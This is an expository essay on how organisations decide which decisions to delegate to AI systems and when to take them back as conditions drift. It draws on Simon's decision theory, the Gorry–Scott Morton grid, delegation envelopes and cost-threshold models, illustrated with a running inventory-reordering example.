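# Deciding which decisions to delegate to AI when the structure of problems changes over time

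## Structured and unstructured decisions, and what it means to delegate them

Organisations have handed routine decisions to computers since the 1950s, and they now hand a growing number to AI systems. They usually delegate a decision once they think they understand it well enough for a formula or a trained model to make it without a person looking at each case. If conditions later change, a decision that was automated for years may need a person again. Other decisions become routine after a long period of needing human judgment. An organisation therefore has to keep reviewing which decisions it delegates, because changing conditions can make its earlier choices wrong.

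Stock reordering is the standard example. Suppose a distributor sells four pump seals every working day, about 1,000 a year, and its supplier delivers five working days after an order. Stock has to last those five days, so the distributor reorders when 20 seals remain. For the quantity it uses the economic order quantity (EOQ), a formula that balances the fixed cost of placing an order against the cost of keeping stock:

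Q = √(2DK / h)

D is yearly demand, K is the cost of placing one order, and h is the cost of holding one unit for a year. With K at $16 and h at $5, Q is √(2 × 1,000 × 16 / 5) = 80. The decision now fits in one line: when stock falls below 20 units, order 80. This is similar to the sample ordering rule in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a paper on language models in inventory control.

A computer can apply that rule for years. But if the supplier's factory floods, orders go out and nothing arrives. The program then stops ordering if it counts undelivered orders as stock, or orders another 80 seals every day if it doesn't, and neither helps. Someone has to work out whether to buy from a more expensive supplier, whether a different seal would fit, and which customers should get the last 20. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, note that standard ordering formulas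 assume steady demand and known delivery times and can do badly when either assumption fails. They write that this is why a person commonly makes the final decision in inventory management.

### Simon's phases and the grid of 1971

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon sorted decisions by how far organisations have set procedures for making them. He called a decision programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and the organisation has worked out a definite way of handling it, and nonprogrammed to the extent that it is "novel, unstructured and consequential". He saw these as the ends of a continuum. A decision might lack a ready method because it has not come up before, because its nature is elusive or complex, or because it is important enough to deserve individual treatment. The last reason differs from the others because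 a decision's importance has no bearing on whether a procedure for it could exist. For example, a company might have a good formula for choosing which plant to close and still want people to choose.

Simon also divided decision making into phases. Intelligence, in the military sense, means searching the environment for conditions that call for a decision. Design means inventing and analysing possible courses of action, and choice means selecting one. The phases nest, because working out the options can turn up a new problem that needs its own intelligence, design and choice. *Understanding the Legacy of Herbert Simon to Decision Support Systems* (Pomerol and Adam, 2008) lists a fourth phase, review, in which the decision maker looks back at how earlier choices turned out. Review is the phase that would show that something had changed, but it is probably the easiest to leave out when a machine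 repeats a decision thousands of times.

*A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971), a working paper from MIT's Sloan School of Management, turned these ideas into a guide for choosing what computers should do. It replaced "programmed" and "nonprogrammed" with "structured" and "unstructured" to shift the emphasis from the computer toward the character of the problem. A decision is structured if a stated procedure can carry out all three of Simon's original phases. Reordering stock qualifies when deliveries are predictable and the firm knows demand accurately and its costs reasonably well. A drop in stock below the reorder point reveals the problem, the quantity formula produces a solution, and the program accepts that solution automatically.

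A semi-structured decision has a procedure for one or two of the phases and needs judgment for the rest. Gorry and Scott Morton suggested that when a problem is hard to find but easy to solve, a person and a machine should search for it together, and the machine should then handle the design and choice phases. An unstructured decision has no procedure for any phase, and they thought a system could only support it by supplying data and useful ways of displaying it. The flood made reordering semi-structured at best, because the distributor still has a rule for detecting low stock but none for generating options. Simon argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that a problem's structure depends partly on the abilities of the person or machine solving it, so it is not a fixed property of the problem.

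Gorry and Scott Morton crossed this scale with a classification by Robert Anthony, a Harvard writer on management, who sorted managerial work by its purpose. Strategic planning sets an organisation's objectives and the policies for reaching them. Management control sees to it that managers use resources effectively towards those objectives, and operational control sees to it that specific tasks get done. The resulting grid has six cells, with semi-structured decisions lying between the two rows. These are some of the examples from 1971:

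| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | Inventory reordering | Short-term forecasting | Mix of a tanker fleet |
| **Unstructured** | Job-shop scheduling | Budget preparation | Mergers and acquisitions |

The grid separates a decision's structure from the seniority of the person who makes it, and seniority is a poor guide to whether a computer could make the decision. An oil company's choice between large tankers, small tankers and pipelines is strategic and expensive, yet Gorry and Scott Morton thought a simulation model could largely settle it. Assigning an afternoon's jobs to machines is low-level work, but in 1971 there was no good automatic method for doing it.

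### The moving line

Structured decisions sit above unstructured ones in the grid, and Gorry and Scott Morton wrote that the line between them "is moving down over time". Their example was reordering stock. A well-paid middle manager used to decide when and how much to order, and that manager's skill could make a large difference to profits. By 1971, they wrote, the EOQ rules did this better than most people, on average and for standard items. They gave no figures, and the rules may still do worse than a person on unusual items or in unusual months.

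In their account, the line between structured and unstructured decisions moves because people study decisions. An analyst models how a manager decides, gives the system the phases that a procedure can handle, and leaves the rest to the manager. They expected decisions to become structured steadily without leaving managers short of work, since for every problem solved there would be "ten to turn our attention to".

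Much the same thing is happening now to the work of AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out tasks by operating software. For office tasks that recur with new data, *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to turn earlier successful runs into fixed programs. These programs carried out the actions in code and used a language model only to answer narrow questions at set points. On 120 data-analysis tasks, they were correct on every run and used about one-seventieth as much input text as an agent that worked through each case afresh with written guidance.

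These programs can also return a decision to the model. Before reusing a stored value, such as which worksheet "LA" refers to, the program checks a condition (a guard) and queries the model if the check fails. Stored values sufficed for 37 of the 49 guarded questions, and the other 12 went back to the model's judgment rather than a person's. Sabouri and colleagues leave testing how well the guards cope with changing data to future work, and their benchmark consists of tasks with clear right answers.

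One of their failures shows how a procedure can depend on conditions it doesn't state. A task asked for a comparison of percentage growth, but the written guidance was based on a run that had compared totals instead. The two methods agreed on that run's data, so the grader passed it and the shortcut went into the guidance. Agents following the guidance then scored 0.67 on that task, against 0.87 for agents with no guidance.

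Gorry and Scott Morton called their framework "a static picture, a snapshot", and the movement they described went in only one direction. In their account, the line between structured and unstructured decisions moves as understanding improves, so nothing would make a structured decision unstructured again. But their reordering example depended on facts about the world as well as on understanding: known demand, predictable deliveries and known costs. Those facts can change even if a firm understands the EOQ formula as well as ever. Somebody then has to notice the change, and somebody has to be able to make the decision, which is difficult if the middle manager who used to make it left years ago.

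### What an organisation hands over

In 1971, whether a decision was structured largely determined whether it could be delegated to a computer, because a computer could only follow a procedure that someone had written down. A language model can produce a reorder point without a stated procedure, but it may produce a different one the next time. In a test in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, a model given identical facts recommended reordering at 34 units under one prompt and at 30 under another. An organisation can now delegate an unstructured decision, so it has to decide separately whether it should.

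*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task on someone's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also includes the assignment of responsibility, and with it accountability for the result. It helps to distinguish authority from autonomy, as *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) does for supply chains. Authority determines which decisions a system may make, and autonomy is how independently it makes them in practice. A reordering system might have authority over 5,000 items but very little autonomy if a clerk checks every order.

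Three degrees of delegation are enough for most purposes:

- **Advise.** The system proposes an order of 80 seals, and a buyer decides what to order.
- **Act after approval.** The system writes the purchase order but sends it only once the buyer agrees.
- **Act alone.** The system sends the order, and the buyer may see it afterwards or not at all.

The delegation boundary separates decisions that a system may make alone from decisions that a person makes or must approve.

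Finer scales exist, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their approver steps in only in specified risky situations while the agent handles the rest, so a single kind of decision can be partly delegated. For example, an agent might place orders under $1,000 itself but wait for approval on larger ones. Feng and colleagues also argue that developers choose an agent's autonomy and that capability does not dictate it. Developers may require a very capable agent to consult its user at every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job.

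Some evidence suggests that the choice affects results even when the system stays the same. Baek and colleagues had 69 participants in a classroom play an inventory game with a language model that could consult a standard ordering formula. When participants saw the model's recommendation and reasoning and then set the order themselves, they averaged 0.534 on a normalised profit scale. When the model placed the orders and participants could only offer guidance every four periods, the average was 0.464, no better than the 0.482 the model scored alone. A game with three products is weak evidence about firms, and models have improved since, but the results suggest that people help less by guiding a model occasionally than by making the decisions themselves with its advice.

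Delegating more sometimes gives better results. In a simulated supply chain, Trumpler and colleagues found only a weak link between autonomy and cost overall. More autonomy helped the firms furthest from the customer and harmed those closest. Tomašev and colleagues argue from organisation theory that the right amount of oversight depends on conditions. They think fixed checks suit a stable environment, while an uncertain one needs people to step in as cases arise, and that irreversible actions need tighter control in any environment. If they are right, a degree of delegation that suited last year's conditions may not suit this year's.

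### Three kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the cases a system handles, in how the inputs (X) relate to the outcome (Y), or in what counts as a good decision.

In covariate shift, the mix of cases, P(X), changes, but the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, the distributor might win several building contractors as customers, so that contractors place half the orders instead of a tenth. Contractors still buy in large, irregular batches, so what a forecasting model learned about them remains true, but it may predict their orders badly because it learned from so few of them.

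Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) itself, so the same inputs lead to different outcomes. For example, the supplier moves production overseas, and delivery takes ten working days instead of five. An order placed with 20 seals on the shelf used to arrive as the last one sold, but now the seals run out a working week before it arrives.

Goal drift changes the standard for judging inputs and outcomes, while the inputs and outcomes themselves stay the same. Baek and colleagues express the trade-off between too much stock and too little as a ratio called the critical fractile, p / (p + h), where p is the profit on a unit and h is here the cost of holding a unit for one period. If p is $4 and h is $1, the ratio is 0.8, which means, roughly, holding enough stock to meet demand in 80% of periods. Suppose the owners lose a good customer because an item was out of stock, and decide to treat every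 missed sale as a loss of $19. The ratio rises to 0.95, so the order that was correct before is now too small.

Machine-learning writers usually call concept drift "real drift" and covariate shift "virtual drift." *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) adds "mixed drift" for when both happen at once, as in card fraud, where customers' spending habits and fraudsters' tactics can change together. These writers tend not to treat changes in goals as a separate category. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) illustrates real drift with a reader whose interests change while the supply of news articles does not. That works for a news recommender because it predicts what the reader wants. In reordering, it would hide the fact that the owners' goals can change while the demand and delivery records look the same, so monitoring the data would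 not reveal the change.

The kinds of drift also need different repairs. *What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining for concept drift, and reweighting the existing data or collecting more for covariate shift. Retraining in response to covariate shift wastes labelled examples and can make a model's stated confidence less reliable. After goal drift, someone has to restate the objective before retraining is worthwhile.

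### A worse answer or a different problem

Some drift makes a system worse at the same problem. When delivery time rises from five days to ten, the distributor raises the reorder point from 20 to 40 and the rule works again. The loss before the change may be large, but only a number was out of date, and all three of Simon's phases still have a procedure.

The flood creates a different kind of problem. Baek and colleagues represent an order that never arrives as one with an infinite delivery time. The reorder-point calculation has no usable answer when the delivery time is infinite instead of five days, and better estimates of demand would not help. The useful options are a second supplier, a substitute part or rationing, and the formula cannot produce any of them. Even the criterion may no longer apply, since profit per seal does not determine which customer should go without.

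In both situations a delivery is late and stock is running low, so for a while people in the warehouse can mistake either one for the other. The language models that Baek and colleagues tested could often recognise lost orders, which the formula could not, but they sometimes missed them and human players had to step in. At other times the models mistook random noise for a real shift in demand.

The diagnosis determines what the organisation should do about the system's authority. If the system has merely got worse, the organisation can repair it and perhaps require approval of its orders in the meantime. If the problem has changed in kind, a repaired system will only give better answers to a question that no longer matters much. The organisation then needs to take back decision authority for some or all cases (withdrawal) and have a person, rule or simpler system decide instead (a fallback).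 Neither has to be permanent. A distributor whose supplier fails every winter will eventually write a rule for it, such as buying elsewhere up to a set price after ten days without a delivery, and the decision will then be structured again.

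## Why a decision gains or loses structure

As the distributor's flood showed, a decision can lose structure without anyone forgetting anything. Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* helps explain how by setting out what a problem needs before a solver can treat it as well structured.

### Simon's six conditions

Simon thought that nobody could give a formal definition of a well structured problem. He listed six characteristics instead, and called a problem well structured to the extent that it has them:

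1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal, and every state it might reach or consider on the way.
3. The solver can represent the moves between those states.
4. The solver can represent whatever it learns about the problem.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the world, the solver's account of what each action does is completely accurate.
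6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

The solver's computing power limits what is practicable, which is one reason a problem's structure depends partly on the solver. In Simon's example, chess, the best move is well defined in principle, but a 1973 program could not search far enough to find it, so it chose the move that scored highest on an approximate formula. Finding the highest-scoring move is a well structured problem, though it is only a substitute for the problem of winning. If the opponent then replies in a way the program did not predict, the program has to set up a new problem. Simon concluded that chess is well structured over a single move and ill structured over a whole game.

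Simon saw the same pattern in architecture. An architect who uses a standard plan has a fairly structured job. One who starts afresh has no definite test of a good house and no complete list of options (Simon's list of possible materials includes ice and camel hides). That architect makes progress by working on parts of the house. When working on the heating, the architect remembers that the rooms should stay at 70 degrees and how cold the winters get, and those figures make the heating a structured problem. The house as a whole stays ill structured, because a later choice can undo an earlier one without the architect noticing. An organisation that delegates a large decision in pieces probably runs the same risk, because each AI system can pass its own test even if the pieces fit together badly.

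Simon went further and wrote that it was only a slight exaggeration to say that well structured problems do not exist, "only ISPs [ill structured problems] that have been formalized for problem solvers". If he was right, organisations only ever delegate somebody's formal version of a problem, and the real problem can later diverge from that version.

### Two separate movements

Better methods mostly help with the second, third, fourth and sixth conditions. A faster computer searches more states, and a better model represents more of what matters. Gorry and Morton described this movement toward structure in 1971, and Simon expected it to continue. He thought that to deal with ill structured problems, AI programs mostly needed a very large memory of possibly relevant information, rather than a fundamentally new kind of mechanism. Today's language models arguably have such a memory.

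The fifth condition depends on the world outside the program. The distributor's program assumes that an order placed today puts 80 seals on the shelf in five working days. The flood made that assumption false, and more computing power could not make it true again. The first condition can also fail, because goal drift makes the old test of a good order outdated.

Simon's list implies both movements, although he did not separate them. They can happen at once. A firm might adopt a better demand forecast in the same month that its supplier becomes unreliable, which makes reordering more structured in one respect and less in another. The gain is usually easier to see because somebody in the organisation has to write the procedure or train the model. A loss of structure may need no action by anyone inside the organisation.

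A system can adapt to some changes. Simon described a robot working in a real environment with an internal picture that leaves out most details and is sometimes wrong about the effects of the robot's actions. The robot revises the picture as information comes in, so its problem is well structured at each moment but keeps changing. Simon called short-term, reversible revisions adaptation or feedback, and more or less permanent ones learning. For the distributor, updating today's stock count is feedback, and changing the assumed delivery time from five days to ten is learning. A basic reordering program updates the stock count but doesn't change the assumed delivery time.

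However, Simon also noticed that a solver fits new information into the categories it already has, which tends to preserve its existing version of the problem. The reordering program has fields for stock and outstanding orders but none for floods, so it treats a flood as an ordinary shortage. People do this too, and Simon's remark that the world as perceived is better structured than the world outside applies to both people and programs.

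Kaliardos and Hansman (1999), in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, studied how to divide work between people and automation in systems such as aircraft. They treated structure as a property of the decision process rather than the problem. A structured process prescribes in advance how the system will make a decision, so it can contain only what the designers explicitly understood at the time. Designers can also leave part of the process unstructured and defer that part of the decision until the system is running. Kaliardos and Hansman thought this tends to add flexibility and robustness.

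They counted neural networks as unstructured, alongside intuition and judgment. By their definition, a firm that replaces its ordering formula with a language model makes the process less structured, even if the problem hasn't changed. The firm may gain flexibility but loses some of the formula's consistency.

### When using the system changes the question

In 1980, Peter Keen, a researcher on decision support systems (DSS), described another source of change. A DSS is a computer system that gives a person data, models or recommendations to help them decide, without necessarily deciding for them. Keen argued that using one changes how the person understands the decision, so the system has to change as well. *Business Intelligence (BI) system evolution*, a 2016 case study of an Australian hospital, starts from this argument.

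Keen's adaptive design is a loop between the user, the system and its builder. At the start, nobody understands the user's needs very well, so the builder delivers a simple first version. By working with it, the user learns something about the decision, begins to ask different questions and pushes the builder to extend the system. The user then learns something else from the extended system. Builders therefore cannot write a complete specification first, because successful use will change what the user needs.

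Suppose the distributor's buyer gets a screen that lists every shortage. After a month, the buyer notices that three customers account for most of them and wonders whether those customers should have their own reserved stock. Demand and deliveries have not changed, but the buyer now has a question that they cannot answer with the quantity formula, so reordering has become a less structured decision than it seemed.

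Keen was writing about systems that people use to make decisions. A buyer who rarely looks at the orders the program sends has much less chance to learn anything of this kind. Full delegation may therefore make a decision look more settled than it is, because it removes the person who would have started asking different questions.

Arnott (2004), in *Decision support systems evolution*, built a broader framework that describes changes in a DSS by their cause, type and pace. Cognitive triggers come from users and their work with the system, as in Keen's loop, while environmental triggers come from outside the user, the developer and the system. Either can lead to new functions in an existing application or to a new application. Change can be continuous, come in bursts between long quiet periods, or come in rarer, more radical jumps.

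### One hospital's system

The hospital study applied Arnott's framework to a business intelligence system, which combines data from across an organisation for reports and analysis. The hospital and two partner institutions kept their data in several thousand databases, and the finance department began trying to bring them under control in 2011. In 2015 the researchers interviewed six members of the development team.

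Small changes had both kinds of trigger. Once users saw what data the system held, they wanted more of it. The project's information architect said they might look at blood donations one week and pathology results the next. The hospital also added a dashboard, partly because users wanted more control over their reports and partly because vendors were promoting the feature. A merger with two other hospitals brought in new sources of data.

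*Business Intelligence (BI) system evolution* attributes all three major changes to a hospital's BI system to environmental triggers. In late 2011 the hospital created a platform for both management and clinical decisions. It later added a tool to collect data for clinical audits and research. In 2015, after a single team had struggled to serve both managers and clinicians, it split the system in two and gave each group its own team.

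The label "environmental" doesn't seem to quite fit the 2015 split, because the immediate trigger was a reorganisation of the hospital's own development team, which is hardly external to the developer. The hospital reorganised the team because management and clinical decisions called for different skills in the people gathering requirements. The developers may equally have been slowly discovering that they had treated two problems as one.

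The interviews could not settle this, because the researchers spoke to developers but no users. They acknowledge that they may have missed cognitive triggers for the same reason. They also chose the hospital through their own professional contacts. A single case like this can show that events with little connection to how people use a support system can reshape it, and can suggest what to look for elsewhere, but not that environmental triggers usually cause the big changes. It is also a weak test of Arnott's framework, since almost any event would count as cognitive, environmental or both. The hospital's system informed decisions without making them, so its history is only indirect evidence about delegation.

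Most of the developers described long stable stretches interrupted by jumps, but a stable system did not always suit its users. Sometimes the team lacked the money or staff to make changes that people already wanted. An organisation should probably be just as careful about a delegated decision that has run untouched for five years, because nobody may have had time to check whether it still fits.

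### Whether people do any better

Taking a decision back from a machine helps only if the person who receives it can make it well. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes when that is likely. The two psychologists came from rival schools. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment failed, and Klein had spent much of his on professionals, such as fire commanders, whose intuition often worked. They expected to disagree about many things but found that they mostly agreed.

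Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must have stable relationships between cues a person could identify and what happens next, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with fast, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions and could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. People who pick individual stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not meet both, however experienced they are. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because a faulty one can feel the same.

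So human judgment also suffers when regularities disappear. A buyer may have learned over twenty years that one supplier's "early next week" means Thursday, but the flood makes that knowledge worthless. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where unexpected damage has stripped the heat shielding from the structural supports. Fighting other fires gives them little chance to learn how that building will behave.

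People do have an advantage that may survive the change, which is the ability to recognise that a situation is abnormal. Klein regards this ability as one of the signs of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, notice that a case fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. This skill is different from good intuition about what to do. An experienced buyer might see sooner than the program that something is wrong with the supplier, and still misjudge how long the trouble will last. The case for handing the decision back therefore rests more on the person's ability to notice and investigate than on their instincts about the answer.

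Formulas have a good record in ordinary conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgments with mechanical predictions. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. Formulas do better when cues are weak, because they use them consistently, and when an environment is so predictable that the main danger is a person's lapse of attention. But these studies compared accuracy, and do not show whether formulas or professionals would do better after a change. Kahneman and Klein recommend a formula only where changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete, and they want people to keep monitoring both its performance and the environment. Experiments that vary predictability directly provide better evidence about the effects of change.

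### Does structure still matter?

One could object that this is out of date, since current AI systems write reports, plan projects and fix software without a stated procedure. Kaliardos and Hansman wrote in 1999 that a person was essential in most reasonably complex decision systems. Their evidence included the disappointing results of expert systems, programs that tried to capture a specialist's knowledge as written rules. Those results are weak evidence about current systems, which don't need such rules.

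The objection is right that whether a procedure exists is no longer a good test of whether an AI system can produce a useful answer. But Simon's first condition is about testing a solution, and a problem can meet it without meeting the others. Simon's example was proving theorems in formal logic. A mechanical proof checker can test any proposed proof, yet finding the proof may take ideas from outside the original formulation, which makes the problem ill structured.

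On this view, delegation now depends on whether somebody can check the result. An organisation should therefore be more willing to delegate a software repair that must pass a set of tests than a judgment about which customers deserve scarce stock, although neither has a stated procedure.

One argument for giving AI only work that somebody can check is that AI does worse at other work, but a rule based on that could quickly go out of date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that models can complete increasingly long tasks, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Those are largely software tasks, so the trend is weaker evidence about open-ended work.

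A better reason to care about checking applies even if AI is good at open-ended work. A system that succeeds half the time is very useful if someone can easily pick out the successes, and much less useful if nobody can. Checking also matters after delegation, because the organisation needs some way to find out if the environment changes and the system's decisions get worse. A firm could not tell from good average performance on hard-to-score tasks last year that its own system went wrong in March.

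Some decisions are harder to check than others, though, and a check can mislead. The distributor learns within days whether an order arrived in time. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease himself and got clear feedback that confirmed a worthless method. A useful check has to be reasonably independent of the decision it tests, and somebody has to revisit it when the organisation's goals change.

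When an organisation decides whether to delegate a decision to a current AI system, it therefore seems better to ask first how well the decision can be checked, rather than how structured it is. Structure is still informative about what happens later. People can inspect the assumptions in a written procedure and ask which one has failed. If the process is unstructured, they may have only the results to judge by, so the quality of the check matters more.

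### Delegation envelopes

An organisation can supply some of the missing structure by limiting what a system may do instead of specifying how it does it. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose that organisations define a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an AI agent may take without asking. The proposal is conceptual and has no new data. Armesto and Kolb are both executives at Taller Technologies, which develops two of the systems they use as examples.

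An action *a* falls inside the envelope D only if it meets four conditions:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

A is the set of actions available to the agent, and ∧ means "and". The condition σ requires that the action fits the task as the organisation intends it, ε that it rests on permitted and current evidence, π that it follows an approved method, and ι that the agent has the authority to take it. The agent acts inside the envelope and asks at the edge. It must refer anything outside the envelope to someone else or do nothing.

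Armesto and Kolb's main example is an agent that rebooks business travel. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old. An international trip goes to a person, even if the agent has found an excellent flight. The agent can therefore have a good answer that it isn't authorised to act on, and Armesto and Kolb expect that more reasoning would not help in such cases.

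Often the agent can only estimate whether the conditions hold. The envelope then includes an action if

Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. Suppose the distributor sets the threshold at 0.90 for a $400 order and 0.99 for a $40,000 one. If the agent is 98% sure of each condition, and the conditions are independent, it is about 92% sure of all four (0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92). It can send the small order and must ask about the large one.

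A sequence of actions can be forbidden even when each action is permitted. An organisation might let an employee draft and approve payments, but never approve a payment they drafted. Armesto and Kolb therefore add limits on whole sequences of actions, including limits on their cumulative risk.

The flood shows why those limits matter. Each morning the distributor's agent orders another 80 seals. The item is correct, the stock count is current, the ordering method is approved and the cost is below the agent's limit, so every order is inside the envelope. A cap on the total value of undelivered orders would stop the orders after a few days, even if nobody had foreseen a flood. That is an advantage over trying to list everything that could go wrong. But somebody would have to think of the cap, and it would limit the waste without finding another supplier.

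Armesto and Kolb also suggest when an organisation could let an agent absorb a recurring routine into its normal behaviour. The routine should be frequent, have stable written conditions and a good record of compliance, and survive tests that vary those conditions. People should also be able to monitor it and to reverse or contain its foreseeable failures. These criteria are in effect a test for when a decision has gained enough structure, but Armesto and Kolb offer no similar test for when it has lost that structure. They warn that an agent could silently reuse an outdated approval pattern, but do not say how an organisation would learn that the pattern was outdated.

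## Models of when to delegate and when to take a decision back

A delegation envelope limits what an agent may do, but a firm also needs a rule for moving those limits when conditions change. Tomašev and colleagues argue that existing methods of delegating to AI agents rely on simple heuristics and can't adapt to changes in the environment. Several recent papers try to improve on these methods with mathematical models. Most of them build on a comparison of what a decision costs, including mistakes, when a person makes it and when an AI system makes it.

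### The break-even error rate

Suppose the distributor makes 1,000 reorder decisions a week, and a wrong one costs $200 on average in lost sales or surplus stock. A buyer's time costs $6 a decision, and buyers get 8% of decisions wrong, so a buyer's decision costs 6 + 0.08 × 200 = $22. The AI system costs $1 a decision to run. If it errs at rate e, it breaks even with the buyers when

1 + 200e = 22, so e = 10.5%

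The AI can make more mistakes than the buyers and still be worth using, because it saves $5 of labour on every order. It normally errs 4% of the time, but its error rate jumps to 15% when customers change how they order.

| Situation | Cost with a buyer | Cost with the AI | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (AI errs 4%, buyers 8%) | $22 | $9 | AI, by $13 |
| Shock affects the AI only (15%, 8%) | $22 | $31 | Buyers, by $9 |
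| Shock affects both (15%, 14%) | $34 | $31 | AI, by $3 |

If the shock affects only the AI, delegation loses $9,000 a week, and the firm should consider taking the decision back. If the shock confuses the buyers as well, the AI still costs the firm less than the buyers would, and the firm should keep delegating. A firm that watched only the AI's error rate would see 15% in both cases. To tell them apart, it needs a current estimate of how well the buyers would do, which is hard to get once they have stopped making the decision.

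The example leaves out the cost of supervising the AI. Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-consequence work, monitoring and assurance might cost enough to make people the cheaper choice. In the example, supervision costing more than $13 an order would cancel the saving even in normal times.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) concludes from its model that once an AI is cheaper than a person after allowing for risk, the cheapest allocation never returns the work to that person. This result requires the person's costs to stay fixed and switching costs to be negligible, and the paper lists increased AI risk among the changes that could reverse it. A shock that raises the AI's error rate is such a change, so the theorem, which mostly covers cases without drift, is compatible with the example.

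### Separate thresholds for withdrawal and restoration

Moving a decision is expensive. Suppose each switch costs the distributor $18,000 to reassign staff, retrain them and change the ordering software. Taking the task back and later returning it costs $36,000, so at $9,000 a week it pays only if the shock lasts more than four weeks. During a three-week port strike, the firm would do better to put up with $27,000 of bad orders. (This assumes that it learns of the shock at once.)

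Switching costs also make a single threshold a bad rule. Suppose the AI's error rate alternates between 10% and 11%. A manager who switches whenever the rate crosses 10.5% pays $18,000 each time for an advantage of $1,000 a week. Some of the crossings would be sampling noise, because if an auditor checks 200 orders a week, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about two percentage points.

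Two thresholds avoid most of this. Suppose managers expect the current error rate to last about six weeks and want each switch to pay for itself in that time. A switch then has to save $3,000 a week, or $3 a decision, which equals 1.5 percentage points of error. They should withdraw authority when the AI's error rate rises above 12% and restore it when the rate falls below 9%. Between those rates, the decision should stay with whoever has it. A manager who expects to reverse the switch soon should demand a bigger saving, because the firm will also pay to switch back.

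The thresholds can also differ for reasons other than switching costs. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) describes agents that turn repeated tasks into fixed habits. In its design, a failed check or a drift detector can reduce a habit's autonomy without authorisation, but a person must authorise every increase. That seems sensible where withdrawal is nearly free, such as when an agent goes back to reasoning through each case. The distributor would pay $18,000 for every false alarm, so it should want more evidence before withdrawing.

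Restoration is also difficult because an AI system that no longer places orders produces no record of whether it has recovered. The firm can get some evidence by running the system in shadow, where it generates orders that nobody sends. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, a percentage of the savings from automation pays for such shadow runs. The buyers' 8% error rate may also be out of date, because they may have lost capacity while the AI system placed the orders. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) shows in a model that lost human capacity need not return when AI use ends.

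### Checking some of the work

In the reordering example, the total cost is a straight line in the share of orders that the AI handles. The best share is therefore always all or nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula in which an intermediate share can be best, because unreviewed errors spread:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

T is the expected cost per action, a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of a review, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. β measures how much unreviewed actions compound one another's errors. If β is zero, the firm should review everything when h exceeds c and nothing otherwise. If β is positive and h is below c, the value of a that minimizes T is (c − h) / (2βh), up to a maximum of 1.

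If β is 1.5 and the harm from a single action is 80% of the cost of reviewing it, only about 8% of actions should go unreviewed, even though each review costs more than the harm from one action. Reviewing nothing becomes the best choice only when harm falls to a quarter of the review cost. The paper presents the formula as a conceptual model and doesn't estimate β, so the 8% is an illustration. Still, the formula suggests that a firm can lose money by judging each action on its own.

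The person using the AI often decides how much to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the paper's illustrative setting, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating without checking lowers the success rate. If the worker catches half of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, the rate rises to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 78%.

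The worker's payoff is again linear in how much they delegate, so a tiny change in their skill at spotting errors can switch their best choice from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. The worker may also lose less from a failure than the firm does, and so rationally check less than the firm would like. Huang and colleagues' model is static, but if its logic carries over to changing conditions, slow drift in an AI's quality could suddenly change whether the worker or the AI makes a decision in practice, even if no manager has changed what should be delegated.

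### Authority as a weight

A firm can also divide authority within a single decision. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, blends the AI's recommendation with a reference, which is a recommendation from a process that the organisation has validated independently:

action = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference)

If the AI recommends ordering 120 seals, the EOQ formula gives 80, and the weight α on the AI's recommendation is 0.25, the firm orders 90. Setting α to 1 delegates the decision fully, and setting it to 0 takes it back from the AI.

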